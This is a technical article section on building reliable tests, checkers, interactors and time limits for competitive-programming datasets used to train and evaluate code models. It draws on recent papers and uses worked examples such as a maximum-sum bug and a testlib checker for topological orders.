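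With 39 tests, about the average in HardTests, the 90% threshold lets two solutions differ on three tests and still count as agreeing. This makes sense if the three inputs are illegal, because correct programs can behave differently on those. But if one of the two solutions has the maximum-sum bug and the suite has one all-negative list, the pair still counts as agreeing because it matches on 38 of 39 inputs. The filter then drops the all-negative list, the only input that could have caught the bug. Correct programs still pass, but the suite catches fewer incorrect ones than it would have with that input.

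### Expected outputs from a vote among models

Problems invented by a model have no human solutions. *rStar-Coder* used GPT-4o to write 1.57 million such problems and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write several solutions to each. If a majority of the solutions gave the same outputs on all the test inputs, it accepted both those solutions and their outputs. This assumes that wrong solutions tend to produce different outputs from one another, while correct ones agree. The paper reports that 96.8% of the outputs chosen this way were correct.

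Only 24% of the new problems (380,560) survived the filter. The rest presumably include both nonsensical problems and sound ones that QwQ-32B couldn't solve consistently. The survival rate was 33% for problems modeled on AtCoder's and 7% for those modeled on the IOI's, which suggests that the filter removes hard problems disproportionately. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the rate was also only 7% for problems modeled on those of LeetCode, a site for interview practice.

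Wu and colleagues take a separate vote on each input in X-Coder. If m candidate solutions produce outputs y_i^1, …, y_i^m on input x_i, the expected output is

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(y_i^j = y),$$

the most common output. As written, the formula doesn't require a majority, so three matching votes out of eight can be enough if the other five differ. Wu and colleagues also use the voted outputs to choose the best solution, scoring the candidates on half of the tests and confirming the winner on the other half. They discard the task if a different candidate wins there.

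In a test of the vote on 500 existing problems with known outputs, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, 94.4% of the voted outputs were right with 4 solutions per problem, 94.7% with 8 and 95.1% with 16. Quadrupling the number of solutions therefore removed about one in eight errors, whereas it should have removed most of them if the solutions made mistakes independently. On the problems from CodeChef, another contest site, accuracy was 92.8% regardless of the number of solutions.

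The errors also cluster by problem. In a related test with 20 known tests per problem, the solutions chosen from 8 candidates passed 92.2% of the tests overall and passed all 20 on 85% of problems. If failures had been independent, only about 20% of problems would have passed all 20. Clustering benefits a dataset because most problems are entirely correct, but the faulty ones tend to have errors on many tests.

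Human auditors checked 150 of X-Coder's synthetic tasks and judged the voted outputs correct in 87.3% of them. In 94% of the incorrect cases, the task asked for a function without specifying any input or output format, and the expected outputs were empty. Every candidate solution probably defined the function and printed nothing, so the vote counted them as agreeing perfectly. Wu and colleagues added a rule that rejects such tasks.

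The X-Coder paper argues that the remaining errors do limited damage, because its reward is the share of tests passed and all eight attempts at a problem face the same tests. A wrong expected output that lowers every attempt's score equally cancels out when training compares the attempts. The paper concedes that this fails if the error favors some solutions over others. A bug in the reference solution does this, because it favors programs with the same bug. For example, a reference solution to the maximum-sum problem might wrongly output 0 for an all-negative list. If one of 20 tests uses such a list, a correct program scores 0.95 and a program with the bug scores 1, so training pushes the model towards the bug.

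### Brute-force solutions written by models

A model may be able to write a slow solution even when it can't find the fast algorithm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ALGO* by prompting ChatGPT for either an efficient solution or the most straightforward one, however slow. They ignored speed when judging both.

| Problems | Brute-force solutions correct | "Efficient" solutions correct |
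|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval (simple functions) | 70.1% | 72.5% |

Wrong algorithms cause the gap on contest problems, since slow programs lost no points. There is no gap on HumanEval, where the task description nearly spells out the code. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for the difference still applies to problems at the edge of a model's ability.

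ALGO used the brute force as an oracle, a program whose outputs are assumed to be correct. In one example, a LeetCode problem, a mechanic of rank r needs r·n² minutes to repair n cars, and the task is to finish all the cars as early as possible. For ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 and ten cars, there are 286 ways to divide the work. Trying them all gives a minimum of 16 minutes, with two cars each for the first three mechanics and four for the last. ALGO rejected a greedy program that assigned cars by a simple rule because its result differed from the brute force's, while the result of a program using binary search matched. ALGO limited each input variable to a length of 10 and skipped any test on which the brute force ran out of time, so its tests barely measure speed.

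When AutoCode (Zhou et al.) invents a new problem, the model writes a statement, an efficient reference solution and a brute force. Both programs run on a full test suite that covers the small cases thoroughly. AutoCode keeps the problem only if the checker finds the two programs' outputs consistent on every test, though the brute force may time out on large ones. This filtered out 27% of the problems Zhou and colleagues call error-prone and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

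These figures imply that the check also removed correct solutions. If the 27% is a share of all the problems, which fits the other two numbers, then 73 of every 100 problems remained, about 69 of them with a correct reference solution. The check removed about 10 of the 14 wrong solutions, but also about 17 of the 86 correct ones, presumably because the brute force or the checker was wrong. This loss is worth accepting when new problems can be generated without limit. The 6% of remaining solutions that are wrong either make the same errors as the brute force or fail only on tests too large for the brute force to finish.

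A majority vote among many brute-force solutions seems an obvious improvement. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that tests its own solutions before submitting them, samples 16 brute-force programs per problem and accepts an output if at least 9 agree. Even if each program had only ALGO's 72% chance of being right, 9 or more of 16 independent programs would be wrong on fewer than 2% of problems, and the vote would accept a wrong output only if at least 9 programs gave the same one.

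The actual results were much worse. The procedure produced no usable tests for 30% of problems with DeepSeek-V3.2, 32% with Qwen3-235B and 60% with GPT-4o. On 117 programs that had already passed the public tests, the tests it did produce caught 40 of the 51 wrong programs but also rejected 19 of the 66 correct ones. Some of those rejections may come from illegal inputs or from problems with several right answers, but sixteen independent opinions would be unlikely to do so badly.

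### How often separate programs fail alike

In N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical software, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran the versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in the geometric calculations.

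In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They ran 23 models through five agent systems, in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed an initial screen of 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

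Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. But based on the published totals, a group of three would average only about 0.3 failures if the programs failed independently. Voting is therefore worth using to label tests, although calculations like the 2% above vastly overstate its reliability.

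Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the same thing on 224 contest problems with twelve models. If two programs fail F_i and F_j of T tests, chance predicts that they share

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

failures. Suppose a suite for the maximum-sum problem has 20 tests, 4 of them all-negative lists. Two programs that both start `best` at 0 would each fail those 4. Chance predicts 0.8 shared failures, and they share all 4. Across the real problems, 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts, and on edge cases such as the largest allowed inputs the figure was 71.8%. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, which they aren't, so part of the overlap arises because some tests trip up everyone. That is no comfort to a voting scheme, which goes wrong precisely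 when a test trips up most of the voters.

Programs that failed in different ways also often had the same flaw. On one grid problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Wrong solutions do give different outputs in such a case, as *rStar-Coder* assumes, so a vote might reject them all, but it would not select a correct output either.

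Mixing models seems to help. Majority votes among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and votes that mixed models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when the new prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on expected outputs. A vote among two solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B was right on 92.6% of outputs, against 89.9% for four solutions from DeepSeek-R1. That gain of 2.6 points is more than three times the gain from increasing the number of voters from 4 to 16 with a single model. However, mixing in weak models can make results worse. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, no combination beat the strongest single model.

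Pairing a brute force with a fast solution creates a kind of diversity that these experiments didn't measure, because the two programs deliberately use different methods. The pairing should catch most mistakes in the algorithm, but it can't catch a misreading of the statement that both programs share. If a model overlooks the word "non-empty" in the maximum-sum problem, its brute force will also consider the empty stretch and will agree with the faulty candidate on all 3,905 small lists, including the 62 on which both are wrong. On a scraped problem, accepted human submissions would give different answers on those 62 lists, and a sample test might also expose the error. A problem that the model invented has no such outside evidence, because the samples come from the same model.

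If the statement of the maximum-sum problem leaves out "non-empty", both 0 and the largest number are valid answers for an all-negative list, and a vote picks whichever more solvers print. Wu and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous tasks by dropping the 36.9% on which GPT-5's program passed none of the voted tests, reasoning that such a strong model fails completely only if something is wrong with the task. This rule may also drop very hard problems, or sound ones with wrong expected outputs. It would keep the maximum-sum problem without "non-empty", since a program following either reading passes every test that contains a number of at least 0.

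## Checkers for problems with more than one right answer

Even a correct expected output causes false rejections if the judge treats it as the only right answer.

A checker can avoid this because it reads the test input as well as the submission's output and the reference output, which setters call the jury's answer. According to a tutorial by the Codeforces user Zlobober, a checker can return "ok", "wrong answer", "presentation error" for badly formatted output, "partially correct" for problems that award points, and "fail" for a mistake by the judges.

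### What can vary in a right answer

| What can vary | Example | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing or letter case | "YES" or "Yes" | Splits the output into tokens and ignores case |
| Decimal digits | 0.3333333 or 0.33333334 | Allows a small numerical error |
| Order of a list | All vertices without predecessors, in any order | Sorts both lists and compares them |
| The whole answer, if any valid one will do | The ordering problem | Tests the output against the rules in the statement |
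| The whole answer, if any of the best ones will do | A path of the greatest total weight | Tests the output against the rules, then compares its value with the reference's |

Ready-made checkers handle the first two rows. For decimals, the usual rule accepts an output p for a reference answer a if

$$|p - a| \le \varepsilon \cdot \max(1, |a|),$$

where ε is the tolerance, often 10⁻⁶. The error may therefore be small in absolute terms or small relative to the answer. Without such a rule, the judge would reject a Python program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and prints 0.30000000000000004 when the stored answer is 0.3.

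The tolerance must suit the problem. If every correct answer is below 10⁻⁶, a program that always prints 0 passes. The rule is also wrong for whole numbers. If the correct count is 123,456,789, a program that is off by one has a relative error of about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so a decimal checker accepts it. The reference answer also needs to be much more precise than the tolerance. If the reference is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ too high and a submission is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ too low, each is within 10⁻⁶ of the true answer, but they differ by 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the submission fails.

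### How many problems need more than a comparison

Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers. Similarly, He and colleagues needed a special judging function for 25.4% of HardTests problems, although that figure may include simpler cases, such as decimal answers.

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for running and judging model-written code, reports a lower share. The language model Qwen3-235B read 34,757 Python problems from a public training collection and marked 14.57% as needing a special judge, about 11.4% because they allowed several outputs and 3.2% because they needed a decimal tolerance. The collection draws on APPS, CodeContests, TACO and a Codeforces dataset, so it contains many easier problems from other sites. The model judged by the statement alone, looking for phrases such as "print any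 of them", so it may have missed problems whose statements don't say that several answers are possible.

On the problems that needed a special judge, 59.01% of the known correct solutions failed when their output had to match the stored output exactly. The others may have passed because the stored output came from the same solution, or because the tests had only one right answer. In the ordering problem, for example, a chain of vertices has only one valid order.

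Wang and colleagues compared their dataset with seven earlier training sets and benchmarks, including APPS, CodeContests and TACO, and none of the seven had custom checkers.

### Two faulty checkers and a sound one

A small case of the ordering problem shows how a checker can go wrong in both directions. The graph has three vertices and the edges 1→2 and 1→3:

```
3 2
1 2
1 3
```

A checker that compares text is too strict for a problem with more than one right answer. If "1 2 3" and "1 3 2" are both right but the dataset stores only "1 2 3", the checker falsely rejects "1 3 2".

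Suppose somebody writes a custom checker in a hurry. It creates an array of positions, one per vertex, all starting at 0. It reads the submission's output and records each vertex's position, counting from 1. Then it tests every edge u→v and rejects the output if u's position is not smaller than v's.

This checker accepts both right answers. It also accepts "2 3 3", which leaves out vertex 1:

| Vertex | Recorded position | Why |
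|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It never appears, so the starting value remains |
| 2 | 1 | It comes first |
| 3 | 3 | It comes second and third, and the later place overwrites the earlier one |

The edges 1→2 and 1→3 pass because 0 is smaller than both 1 and 3. The checker would notice a missing vertex only if some edge led into it. On a graph with no edges, it would accept any numbers, including "1 1 1". It is too loose and causes false acceptances, and more tests of the same kind would not help much because the fault is in the checker.

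A sound checker takes these steps:

1. Read n and m from the test input.
2. Read n numbers from the submission's output, and reject the output if one is missing or outside the range 1 to n.
3. Reject the output if a vertex appears twice. Since there are n numbers in the right range, this also guarantees that no vertex is missing.
4. For every edge u→v in the input, reject the output if u comes after v.
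5. Reject the output if anything follows the n numbers. Otherwise accept it.

In testlib this takes about twenty lines:

```
#include "testlib.h"
#include <vector>
using namespace std;

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerTestlibCmd(argc, argv);
    int n = inf.readInt();
    int m = inf.readInt();

    vector<int> pos(n + 1, 0);
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        int v = ouf.readInt(1, n, "vertex");
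        if (pos[v] != 0) quitf(_wa, "vertex %d appears twice", v);
        pos[v] = i;
    }
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
        int u = inf.readInt();
        int v = inf.readInt();
        if (pos[u] > pos[v]) quitf(_wa, "edge %d->%d points back", u, v);
    }
    if (!ouf.seekEof()) quitf(_wa, "extra output");
    quitf(_ok, "valid order");
}
```

Here `inf` is the test input and `ouf` is the submission's output. The range in `ouf.readInt(1, n, "vertex")` matters because submissions can print invalid values. Without it, a program that printed −42 would make the checker write outside its array and perhaps crash. In another example, from Zlobober, the output starts with the length of a list, and a checker that doesn't test the range treats a length of −5 like 0 and may accept it.

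### Comparing with the reference and verifying from the input

The checker above verifies an order from the input alone and never reads the reference output, so a bug in the reference solution can't affect its verdicts. A checker that compares numbers or words with the stored answer can give wrong verdicts if that answer is wrong.

For problems that ask for the best answer, a checker uses both the input and the jury's answer. In Zlobober's example, the task is to find the heaviest path between two vertices that visits no vertex twice. The graph has four vertices, and edges 1–2 of weight 4, 2–4 of weight 2, 1–4 of weight 4, 1–3 of weight 5 and 3–4 of weight 3. The best path from 1 to 4 is 1 3 4, with weight 8. A checker can confirm from the input that this path exists and weighs 8. It can't easily confirm that no heavier path exists, since that would mean solving the problem, so it compares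 the weight with that of the jury's path.

Suppose the jury's program has a bug and outputs 1 2 4, with weight 6. Zlobober shows a bad checker that returns "wrong answer" whenever the two weights differ, so it would reject the contestant who found the better path. In a good one, the comparison has three results:

- If the jury's path is heavier, the submission gets "wrong answer".
- If the weights are equal, it gets "ok".
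- If the submission's path is heavier, the checker returns "fail", because a valid answer that beats the jury's proves that the jury was wrong.

The good checker also reads both answers with the same function, which tests that the path is legal and calculates its weight. If the jury's path is illegal, the verdict is again "fail". But the checker detects a suboptimal jury path only when a submission finds a better one. A submission that makes the same mistake and also finds 6 gets "ok".

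Zlobober recommends the same design for problems whose answer is either "NO" or "YES" with a proof. If the ordering problem allowed cycles, a program would print "YES" and an order if one exists, and "NO" otherwise. The checker can verify a "YES" by checking the order against the input, but it has to rely on the reference answer for a "NO" unless it also searches for a cycle.

The order of a checker's steps also matters. Wang and colleagues print a model-written checker for their garden problem, in which a program prints the number of flowers it destroys and a map of the squares it covers with concrete. The checker confirms that the total matches the map, compares the total with the jury's, and only then tests whether the map covers the important squares and connects them. A program that prints 0 and a map without any concrete therefore gets "fail", as though it had beaten the jury, even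 though its map doesn't cover the important squares.

In a contest, a person would investigate a "fail" and soon see the mistake. A training pipeline has to handle it automatically. If the pipeline treats "fail" as proof of a faulty problem, one bad program can remove a good problem from the dataset. If it counts "fail" as a wrong answer, a program that beats a faulty reference gets no credit. Moving the comparison to the end would remove the ambiguity, because only a valid map with a lower total could then cause a "fail".

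The same checker reads the jury's total but not the jury's map. If the reference solution produced an illegal map with too low a total, the checker would reject every correct submission for destroying too many flowers.

### How language models write checkers

Wang and colleagues give their model the problem statement and ask whether the problem has several right answers. If not, the model picks one of eight ready-made checkers, including one for whole numbers, three for decimals with different tolerances, one for yes-or-no answers and one that compares the text exactly, spaces included. If there are several right answers, the model writes its own checker.

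Wang and colleagues test each checker on the samples, as they do with validators, using the sample output both as the submission's output and as the reference. They chose this test because most of the errors they saw were custom checkers rejecting correct answers. But both faulty checkers for the ordering problem would pass it. The text comparison accepts the sample because the two files are identical, and the careless checker accepts it because the order is valid. They acknowledge that for some problems the model never produced a correct checker.

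AutoCode also tests checkers on wrong outputs. Zhou and colleagues have a model write 40 cases, each with a legal input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the correct output and the expected verdict. The model then writes three checkers, and AutoCode keeps the one that gets the most verdicts right. The careless checker would get a verdict wrong if one of the 40 outputs repeated a vertex in place of one with no incoming edges, and the text comparison would get one wrong for each case where the output was a valid order that differed from the correct output given. Without this selection, false rejections rose from 1.2% to 1.4%, which is within the margin of error, as was the change for validators.

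*CodeHacker* attacks the checker rather than scoring it, much as it does validators. In a deception attack, the model writes a wrong output that resembles a right one, such as "2 3 3". In a rejection attack, it writes an unusual but valid output, such as "1 3 2" when the reference is "1 2 3".

A mistaken example could break a correct checker, so *CodeHacker* keeps the inputs small enough that the answer is easy to derive and makes the model write out its reasoning. A separate model then audits the input, reasoning and output, and the checker changes only if the audit succeeds. Some checkers still need a human expert because judging an answer can itself be a hard problem. For example, a checker may have to decide whether two graphs are the same apart from their vertex names, or calculate geometric intersections very precisely.

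This process improved the verdicts in both directions. On 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a special judge, after *CodeHacker* had already replaced the validators, the new checkers had these effects:

| | Original checkers | Refined checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted (TPR) | 95.50% | 96.62% |
| Wrong programs rejected (TNR) | 82.08% | 84.04% |

The refined checkers removed about a quarter of the false rejections and a ninth of the false acceptances. Unlike extra tests, a better checker can reduce both kinds of error, since the old checkers were too strict on some problems and too loose on others. Most of the remaining false acceptances occur because the test inputs don't expose the bug.

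### Finding the problems and testing the judges

ScaleBox adds special judges to a collection that has none. A model first reads each problem statement and classifies the problem as allowing several answers, needing a decimal tolerance, or neither, with a confidence score. For each problem it marks as needing a judge, a model then writes one in Python. Zheng and colleagues use a judge only if it accepts the output of a known correct solution and rejects empty or known wrong outputs. Otherwise, the model writes another.

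They measured the quality of these judges on 27 problems from AetherCode that need complicated judging. They ran each judge on correct and incorrect submissions, 529 in all, and compared its verdicts with those of judges that people had written:

| Model that wrote the judges | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
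| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. These judges accept wrong programs more often than they reject correct ones, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. The way the judges are tested before use may explain this. A known correct solution exposes many judges that are too strict, but an empty output exposes only the most lenient ones.

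A TNR of 88.5% is low for training. If a model solves 100 of 1,000 attempts at such problems, a judge with the best rates in the table would accept 96 of the correct programs and about 104 of the 900 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards would go to wrong programs. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with these judges and with exact comparison, and a later section covers that experiment.

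ScaleBox's template exits with code 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, codes that Kattis avoids, so the system records a judge crash as a wrong answer. ScaleBox also stores the submission's output in `answer.txt`, whereas `ans` in testlib is the jury's answer, so a person or model who confuses the two conventions could write a judge that checks the wrong file.

ScaleBox runs the special judge only if a program's output differs from the stored answer. This saves time, and checking takes a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues set aside 8,000 of their 25,000 processor cores for the machines that manage each submission's tests and run the checkers. The shortcut also prevents a faulty judge from rejecting a program that prints the stored answer. But if the stored answer is wrong, a program that prints the same wrong answer passes without the judge running. A dataset builder can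 guard against this by running the judge once on every stored answer.

A system that solves new problems has no trusted answers to store. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of cooperating AI agents that write a contest program and test it before submitting it. In a live contest the agents see only the sample tests, so a model also writes the reference solution. One agent, the Oracle, writes a generator, a validator and, where necessary, a checker. It confirms that the reference solution reproduces the sample outputs, then tries to certify the expected outputs for further inputs.

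The Oracle uses a custom checker if there is one, otherwise a solution believed to be correct, and compares text only as a last resort. It keeps the tests if it can certify more than a threshold share of them. If the problem has several right answers, it also requires evidence from a custom checker, because comparing two programs' outputs is weak evidence when two correct programs may print a graph's vertices in different orders. The tests therefore depend heavily on the checker. A careless checker would certify an order with a missing vertex, and a looser checker certifies a larger share of the tests.

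### Leaving these problems out

The simplest way to avoid faulty checkers is to drop every problem that needs a checker. This would remove about a quarter of the Codeforces problems, including the tasks in which a program has to construct something. It also requires identifying the problems that need checkers, and the obvious test misses some of them.

That test runs each problem's known solution against the stored outputs and drops the problem if the solution fails. In ScaleBox's training data, a model marked about 2,800 of 26,000 problems as needing a special judge, but the known solution failed the text comparison on only about 1,200 of them. The other 1,600 would stay in the dataset, and a correct program that printed a different valid answer would get no reward. Filtering by TPR, as Wang and colleagues do, is more reliable because it uses many correct submissions, which are unlikely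 to all print the same order.

A dataset builder could also rewrite the task so that only one answer is right, for example by asking for the lexicographically smallest order. A plain comparison would then be correct, but the problem would be different, and the usual first-come, first-served method would no longer work. The builder would also need new solutions, because the known submissions would no longer match the statement.

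### Interactive problems

Interactive problems need an interactor to judge the whole exchange of messages. A tutorial on Codeforces uses the example of a guessing game. The judge picks a whole number between 1 and 10⁹, and the program may make up to 50 guesses. The judge replies 0 if the guess is too small, 2 if it is too large and 1 if it is right. A program that always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs at most 30 guesses.

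The interactor reads the hidden number from the test input, answers each guess, counts the questions and decides the verdict. It rejects a program that guesses a number outside the range or runs out of questions. It can also write a log, which a checker reads afterward. Both programs must flush each message, sending it immediately instead of holding it in memory, or each may wait forever for the other.

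A stray line in the tutorial's sample interactor sends the hidden number to the submission before the first question. A program that repeats this number back wins with one question. A program that follows the problem statement takes the number as the reply to its first guess, reads every later reply one question late, and will probably lose.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, a benchmark of interactive problems, define the exchange formally. Let x be the hidden test, S the submission, J the interactor and τ the transcript, the record of all messages so far. In round t, the submission asks q_t and the interactor replies r_t:

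$$q_t = S(\tau_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = J(x, \tau_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} \circ (q_t, r_t),$$

where ∘ adds the new messages to the transcript. The judge accepts the program only if the transcript follows the required format, the number of questions stays within the limit and the final answer is right for x. An ordinary checker needs only the final output, but here a right answer after 51 questions is still a failure.

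Because J depends on the transcript, the interactor doesn't have to choose the hidden number in advance. A program that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on passes if the hidden numbers in the tests are 1, 7 and 42. An adaptive interactor would give whichever reply rules out the fewest numbers, so after 50 guesses nearly a billion would remain and the program would fail. InteractBench uses adaptive interactors only where the problem statement allows them, since a program may rely on the hidden value being fixed.

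#### Selecting an interactor

In AutoCode, Zhou and colleagues test interactors with mutants, which are copies of the reference solution that a model has deliberately broken with small changes, such as replacing < with ≤, shifting a value by one or dropping a check. In one example, a program must find a hidden tree by querying pairs of vertices. The mutant compares a vertex number with a group label where it should compare two group labels. It passes the sample but fails on many larger trees.

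The model writes three interactors. AutoCode gives priority to those that accept the original reference solution, and among these it picks the one that rejects the most mutants. In the guessing game, this would favor an interactor that hides awkward numbers, such as 1 and 10⁹, over one that always hides 500,000,000, because a program that starts in the middle finds that number on its first guess even if its later steps are broken.

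This method can give an interactor a higher score for being too strict, because the reference solution is the only correct program in the test. If an interactor wrongly stopped programs after 30 questions, the reference solution would still pass. The interactor would also gain a point for every mutant that needs between 31 and 50 questions, although the statement allows that many. AutoCode's 98.7% agreement with official verdicts on its 720 recent problems covers interactive and ordinary problems together, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

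The InteractBench team used more evidence for each problem. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted generators and interactors. GPT-5.2 then chose among the generators and turned the records of failed runs into feedback for the next draft. An interactor had to accept 15 submissions that the official judge had accepted, and reject 15 mutants and 15 submissions that the judge had rejected. If three rounds failed, human experts took over, as happened for 31 of the 322 problems. Where the platform's rules allowed it, the team also submitted a few model-written programs per problem to the official judge and compared the verdicts.

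Testing an interactor on 15 correct submissions is much better than testing it on one, but it can still miss a fault. An interactor that wrongly rejected a tenth of all correct programs would still accept all 15 about 21% of the time, if they were chosen at random.

#### What is missing without interactors

Most datasets, including CodeContests+, leave out interactive problems. Li and colleagues count 21 such problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 23 in LiveOIBench and 17 in CodeElo. CodeElo submits programs to Codeforces for judging, which is impractical on a large scale because Codeforces prohibits automated submissions.

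Interactive problems test skills that ordinary ones don't. The best model in the InteractBench experiments, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 55.4% of the problems on a single attempt and 36.7% of the hard ones. Those scores date from late 2025, and later models have probably improved on them. Wrong answers made up 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts, while about 26% broke the message format, asked too many questions or stopped responding. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 40% of failures were programs that hung. Li and colleagues suggest that this model sometimes mistook an interactive task for an ordinary one and never asked a question.

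## Time limits and tests of efficiency

A checker checks only a program's output. With no time limit, a judge would have to accept programs that try every possible answer, and most contest problems would become easy, because contestants can usually think of a slow method immediately. A time limit makes speed part of correctness, but it works only if the tests include inputs that make slow programs exceed it.

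### Size and shape

He and colleagues illustrate this with the task of summing the distances from every vertex to the root in a rooted tree of n vertices, where each edge has a length. A simple program walks from each vertex up to the root, adding edge lengths as it goes. A faster one visits parents before children and gets each distance by adding one edge length to the parent's distance, which takes n − 1 additions on any tree.

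The number of steps the simple program takes is the sum of the depths of all the vertices. In a chain, where each vertex's parent is the one before it, the depths are 0, 1, …, n − 1 and the sum is n(n − 1)/2. In a random tree, where each new vertex's parent is a randomly chosen earlier one, the sum grows only like n log n.

| Tree | Steps in the simple program | Steps in the fast program |
|---|---|---|
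| Chain of 1,000 vertices | 499,500 | 999 |
| Random tree of 100,000 vertices | About 1.1 million | 99,999 |
| Chain of 100,000 vertices | About 5 billion | 99,999 |

Even at a billion steps per second, the simple program needs 5 seconds on the long chain. It needs about a thousandth of a second on the random tree, so with a two-second limit it passes any number of random tests. It also passes a test with a chain of 50,000 vertices and the other 50,000 attached directly to the root, which takes about 1.25 billion steps. A tree of this size exposes the program only if its average depth is above 20,000. Attaching the other 50,000 vertices to the far end of the chain instead would expose it by raising the total to about 3.75 billion steps, but other slow programs need trees of other shapes.

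A limit separates some kinds of algorithm much better than others. These are the step counts for four common growth rates at n = 100,000, ignoring constant factors:

| Growth | Steps |
|---|---|
| n log n | 1.7 million |
| n (log n)² | 28 million |
| n √n | 32 million |
| n² | 10 billion |

The first and last differ by a factor of about 6,000, so a limit can reject every quadratic program and still accept an inefficient implementation of the n log n method. The middle two are so close that the details of the code matter more than the choice of algorithm, and no limit can reliably separate them.

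### Setting the limit

ICPC judges place the limit between their slowest acceptable solution and their fastest unacceptable one, and they need some margin on both sides. Let S be the running time of the slowest solution that should pass and F that of the fastest one that should fail, each on its worst test. With safety factors a and b, the limit T has to satisfy

$$a \cdot S \le T \le \frac{F}{b},$$

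which is possible only if F is at least a·b·S. Take a factor of 2 on each side as an example. If S is 0.6 seconds and F is 9 seconds, any limit between 1.2 and 4.5 seconds works, and a setter would probably choose 2. If F is only 1.8 seconds, nothing works, since F would have to be at least 2.4.

The setter can then raise the bound on n. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 makes a quadratic program four times slower, so F becomes 7.2 seconds. An n log n solution takes slightly more than twice as long, so S becomes about 1.3 seconds, and a limit of 3 seconds now fits.

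Differences in speed between languages complicate this, because a loop in Python can be tens of times slower than the same loop in C++. Suppose the intended method takes 0.1 seconds in C++ and 4 seconds in Python. If the Python version has to pass, S is 4 seconds and every unacceptable program must take at least 16 seconds, including a well-tuned quadratic one in C++. The setter can give up on Python, which the ICPC guidelines permit as long as two of their three language families work. A judge can instead give Python a longer limit, but the setter then has to calibrate that limit separately, with slow Python programs that must fail it. The extra time also helps Python programs that don't need it, such as those that run their loops in a library written in C.

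Running times also vary from one run to the next. A careful setter measures each solution several times and uses the slowest measurement for S and the fastest for F. The variation matters more when there are many large tests, because a program has to stay within the limit on all of them. Suppose a correct program has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit on any one test. With 50 such tests, the judge rejects it about 40% of the time. If the judge reruns a test once before declaring a timeout, that falls to about 0.5%.

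### Slow programs that pass the datasets' tests

In DeepMind's check of CodeContests, 46% of the accepted programs were wrong or too slow. Since 4% were wrong, about 42% gave right answers too slowly. He et al. cite the full 46% as correct but inefficient, which slightly overstates the share. The check covered only 50 problems and used programs from a small 2022 model, but there is newer evidence that the tests are too small.

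Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, timed the original CodeContests tests on the problems they used for training. The average time was 0.088 seconds and 99% took less than 0.463 seconds, so a 2-second limit has little effect on tests like these.

They then tested whether the tests separated fast correct programs from slow ones. For each problem, they required the running times of correct human solutions to have a coefficient of variation (roughly, the spread divided by the typical time) of at least 0.3. At most 3.8% of problems met this standard with the original tests. The team had a language model write ten generators of large inputs per problem, drew 15 tests from each generator, and kept the tests on which human solutions agreed. With these tests, 48.2% of problems met the standard.

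Efficiency tests seem to matter more for programs written by models than for those written by people. In He and colleagues' comparison, the share of wrong programs that failed by running out of time was twice as large for models as for people. The three models they used are old, and stronger ones may choose better algorithms. Still, Chambon and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Qwen3-32B solved 70.0% of problems when only correctness counted, and 43.5% when its program also had to be in the best complexity class.

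### Time limits in a training sandbox

A training pipeline runs model-written programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't do harm. Even with large tests, the time limits scraped with a problem may not suit that sandbox.

The simplest problem is that machines differ in speed. A correct program that takes 1.5 seconds on the setter's machine takes 3 seconds in a sandbox half as fast, and fails a two-second limit. Dataset builders can recalibrate by running accepted human submissions in their own sandbox and measuring S again. They could instead set a very generous limit, but that lets slow programs pass and uses more computing time, because a program stuck in an endless loop occupies a processor until the limit expires. Wang and colleagues report that judging programs during training already takes about as much computation as updating the model.

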